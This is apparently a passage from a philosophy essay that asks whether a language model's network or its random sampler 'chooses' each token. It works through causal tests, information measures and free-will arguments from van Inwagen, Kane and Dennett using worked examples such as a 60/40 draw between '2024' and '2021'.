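To say that a part of the system "chose" a result could mean that:

- the result would have been different if that part had been different;
- that part supplied the information that selected the result;
- that part responds to reasons; or
- that part explains why this happened and not something else.

The table applies these tests to three draws. The first is a forced token, "Paris", with a probability of 99.9%. The second is a 60/40 choice between "so" and "thus" that doesn't affect the answer. The third is the monarch example with the odds changed to 60% for "2024" and 40% for "2021", so that the draw determines whether the answer is King Charles or Queen Elizabeth.

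| Test | "Paris" | "So" or "thus" | "2024" or "2021" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a different part change the result? | Network: yes. Sampler: almost never | Either can change the word. A new draw can't change the answer | Either can change the answer |
| How much information does the draw supply? | About 0.01 bits | 0.97 bits about the word, none about the answer | 0.97 bits about the answer |
| Which part responds to reasons? | Network | Network, but no reason need favour either word | Network, but only in setting the odds |
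| Which part explains why this and not the other? | Network | Sampler | Sampler |

One test of whether the network or the sampler chose a token is whether changing that part would have changed the token. Suppose the network gives "2024" a probability of 60%, so the sampler picks it for any random number below 0.60, and the random number is 0.50. A random number of 0.70 would have given "2021", and so would a network that gave "2024" only 40%. Both the network and the sampler pass the test, so it can't divide the credit between them. The result also depends on the size of the change. Lowering the probability of "2024" from 60% to 55% would not have changed this draw.

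**Supplying information.** A radio's on-off switch and its tuning dial both affect what you hear, but the dial selects among many stations. Philosophers say that the dial is a more specific cause. James Woodward used this idea in a 2010 account of causation in biology, and Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, proposed a way to measure it. Their measure is the mutual information between a cause and its effect when someone sets the cause from outside:

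$$I(\hat{C}; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C})$$

Here $E$ is the effect and $\hat{C}$ is the cause, where the hat means that an intervention set its value. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined until we assign a probability to each state of the cause.

It is easy to measure how much the sampler chose, because its random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the network and prompt fixed, all the information in the output comes from that draw, which gives the figures in the table. There is no obvious way to measure the network's share, because we would have to say which other networks it might have been.

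Suppose there are two equally likely networks. If one always writes "2024" and the other always writes "2021", the network supplies the whole bit of information in the output. If one writes "2024" 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, and both otherwise write "2021", knowing which network is running gives only about 0.03 bits, and the sampler's random number supplies the other 0.97.

Even these shares depend on the order of counting, so no single percentage of a choice belongs to the network. If we count the random number first, it supplies 0.80 bits. A number below 0.40 gives "2024" with either network and one above 0.60 gives "2021", so the network matters only between those values. That leaves 0.20 bits for the network instead of 0.03.

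Biologists draw a related distinction between instructive and permissive causes. A single protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part without containing the plan for it, so they say it merely permits the growth. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses measures of causation to explore whether specificity can clarify this distinction. The draw of "2024" looks permissive in this sense, because it supplies less than one bit and the network then produces a whole paragraph about King Charles.

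The comparison is less apt for a long reply, where the draws can supply hundreds of bits about the wording.

One test of whether the network or the sampler chose a token is whether it responds to reasons. The sampler never does, because its random numbers don't depend on the prompt. The network does, at least in a behavioural sense. For instance, if the prompt mentions that the year is 2024, the probability of "2024" should rise. But once the odds are 60/40, no reason determines which token the sampler draws.

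Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that neither the network nor the sampler chooses. On this account, a system can choose responsibly only if its thoughts mean something to the system itself and it can regard an action as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C is "about" the temperature only for the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's words likewise have meaning only for the people who read them, and that random sampling makes the output more varied without making the system its author.

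Many philosophers hold that a choice can be free even if it is determined, as long as it comes from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but says that language models don't meet it, because they follow statistical patterns and don't recognise reasons as reasons. A model might defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two.

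That example is weak, since people are inconsistent too and a model can compare the two passages if both are in its input. Keshet also writes that training doesn't involve sampling, which is true of learning to predict existing text, but reinforcement learning scores the model's sampled attempts. Neither objection refutes the claim about meaning, which no experiment on token draws could settle. To compare the network with the sampler, it is enough to know that the network takes the content of the prompt into account and the sampler doesn't.

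The network explains why the model wrote "Paris" and not "Lyon". It also explains why "2024" and "2021" were likely answers but "1950" was not, and why "2024" comes up in 60% of runs. Only the random number explains why this run produced "2024" when the last one produced "2021". Someone who asks "Why did it say Elizabeth?" may want either explanation.

### Replaying a decision

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about people. Libertarians about free will believe that we have free will and that it requires choices that nothing beforehand fully determines. Their critics reply that such choices would be a matter of chance.

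Peter van Inwagen's rollback argument imagines that God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before Alice decides whether to lie. In a passage quoted in *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism*, after about a thousand replays she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. As the proportions settle, we become convinced that the next replay is a matter of chance, and it is then hard to see how the original decision was up to Alice. Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen’s criticism of agent-causal theories*, groups this with other arguments that indeterminism undermines free will instead of allowing for it.

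Researchers can run the replays with a language model. If they resample 100 times from just before the year, about 60 runs will end with Charles and 40 with Elizabeth. Van Inwagen's conclusion fits this draw well, because neither the text nor the network determines which answer a particular replay will give.

But the conclusion applies only to that point in the text. After "2024", every replay ends with Charles. The prompt and the trained weights determine the 60/40 odds, so those aren't due to chance either.

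The comparison also fails if the replay restores everything, including the state of the random number generator. The replay would then normally produce the same token every time, whereas Alice's replays differ despite starting from the same past.

Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* compares undetermined choices with the output of a randomising machine. When Clara turns a key, the machine lights up red or white with equal probability. She controls whether a light comes on but not which one. Shabo then imagines a device hidden in her brain that, half the time, scrambles her deliberation and makes her equally likely to turn the key or leave it alone. He argues that if we watched hundreds of replays, nothing would show that her ordinary undetermined decisions were any more up to her than the scrambled ones.

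A sampler is designed to randomise, but it differs from the device in Clara's brain. The device makes both decisions equally likely whatever her reasons, while a sampler at temperature 1 keeps the network's odds. Raising the temperature makes the sampler more like the device. With a top-k of 2 and an extremely high temperature, it would choose each of the top two tokens about half the time, however much the network favoured one of them.

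### Torn decisions and luck

*Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism* (Kane, 2021) defends undetermined choices. Kane thinks they matter most when a person is torn, like a man who badly needs money and is deciding whether to steal from a church poor box. The man's reasons incline him one way without settling his choice, and the conflict creates some indeterminism in his brain. Kane thinks people shape their own characters by making such choices.

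The luck objection, which Kane quotes from Alfred Mele, is that if opposite choices could follow from exactly the same past, the difference between them would be luck, because nothing in the man's character or motives would explain why he made one and not the other.

Kane used to reply that the man is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever he makes, he succeeds at something he was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* objects that trying to make two incompatible choices seems irrational, and that success would make the choice free only if the attempt was already free.

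Kane now says that the man tries to make one choice at a time. If he tries to choose stealing and fails, he makes no choice at that moment, rather than choosing honesty, and can go on thinking. The same deliberation therefore doesn't lead to opposite choices.

Kane's new reply to the luck objection doesn't work for the 60/40 choice of year, even though that choice looks like a torn decision. The sampler has to return a token at every step, and "2024" and "2021" can both follow exactly the same text, so the objection applies in full to the single draw. The closest parallel to Kane's failed attempt spans several tokens, as when a model writes "wait" and goes back over its answer.

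The randomness also has a different source. In Kane's account it comes from a conflict between motives, but a sampler uses a random number at every token, even where nothing is in conflict. A 60/40 split between "so" and "thus" doesn't imply such a conflict.

Another of Kane's examples fits likely tokens better. A man tries to smash a glass table, and it is undetermined whether he will succeed. If the table breaks, he may still be responsible for breaking it. Similarly, if "2024" has a probability of 95% and the sampler draws it, we can reasonably credit the network, even though the sampler had a small chance of drawing another token. The comparison is less convincing at 60%, and if the sampler draws the 40% option instead, it is hard to say what has succeeded.

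Some libertarians answer the luck objection by pointing out that the man had reasons for either choice, and that those reasons made the choice more likely. The same can be said of the two years. But with a sampled model, a random number also accounts exactly for the difference, even though it isn't a reason for either year.

### Chance before judgement

Chance is less troubling if it comes before the decision. Dennett suggests in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) that chance could affect which considerations occur to a person, who then judges them and decides.

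In his example, Jones must choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, and she chooses Swarthmore because of them. A seventh, which comes to mind too late, would have made her choose Chicago. Even someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences might be unable to predict which considerations would occur to her in time. But either decision would make sense given the considerations that had occurred to her.

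This resembles a reasoning model whose early draws introduce an idea and whose later tokens work out its consequences. The resemblance is closest when the model can reject bad ideas. Suppose the sampler draws the wrong year, "2021", in 40% of runs, but the model later corrects nine in ten of these errors. Chance still determines which year appears first, but the corrections remove most of its effect on the final answer, which is right 96% of the time and has an entropy of 0.24 bits instead of 0.97.

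Without that correction, the model is more like the storyteller who says "hole" and carries on. The network may correctly infer Queen Elizabeth from "2021", but it should have rejected that premise.

Dennett also describes harmless kinds of chance. A shopper might pick at random from hundreds of identical soup cans, and it wouldn't matter which. In another example, a machine tells a person at random whether to answer questions with buttons or foot pedals. Nobody can predict which limb will move, but anyone can predict that the answer to "Do fish swim?" will be yes. The choice between "so" and "thus" can likewise be random without changing what the sentence means.

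Dennett says it would be "insane" to want a coin flip after deliberation has identified the best option. A sampler can introduce one if a model finishes its reasoning and still gives "approve" 60% and "deny" 40%, because a random draw then decides the case. Taking the most probable token at that point would remove this coin flip while still allowing random draws during the reasoning.

Dennett's model doesn't need true randomness either. He points out that a computer's deterministic random number generator would work just as well, as long as its output had no pattern relevant to the decision. So his account, unlike the rollback argument, applies to an ordinary sampler even if its draws are determined.
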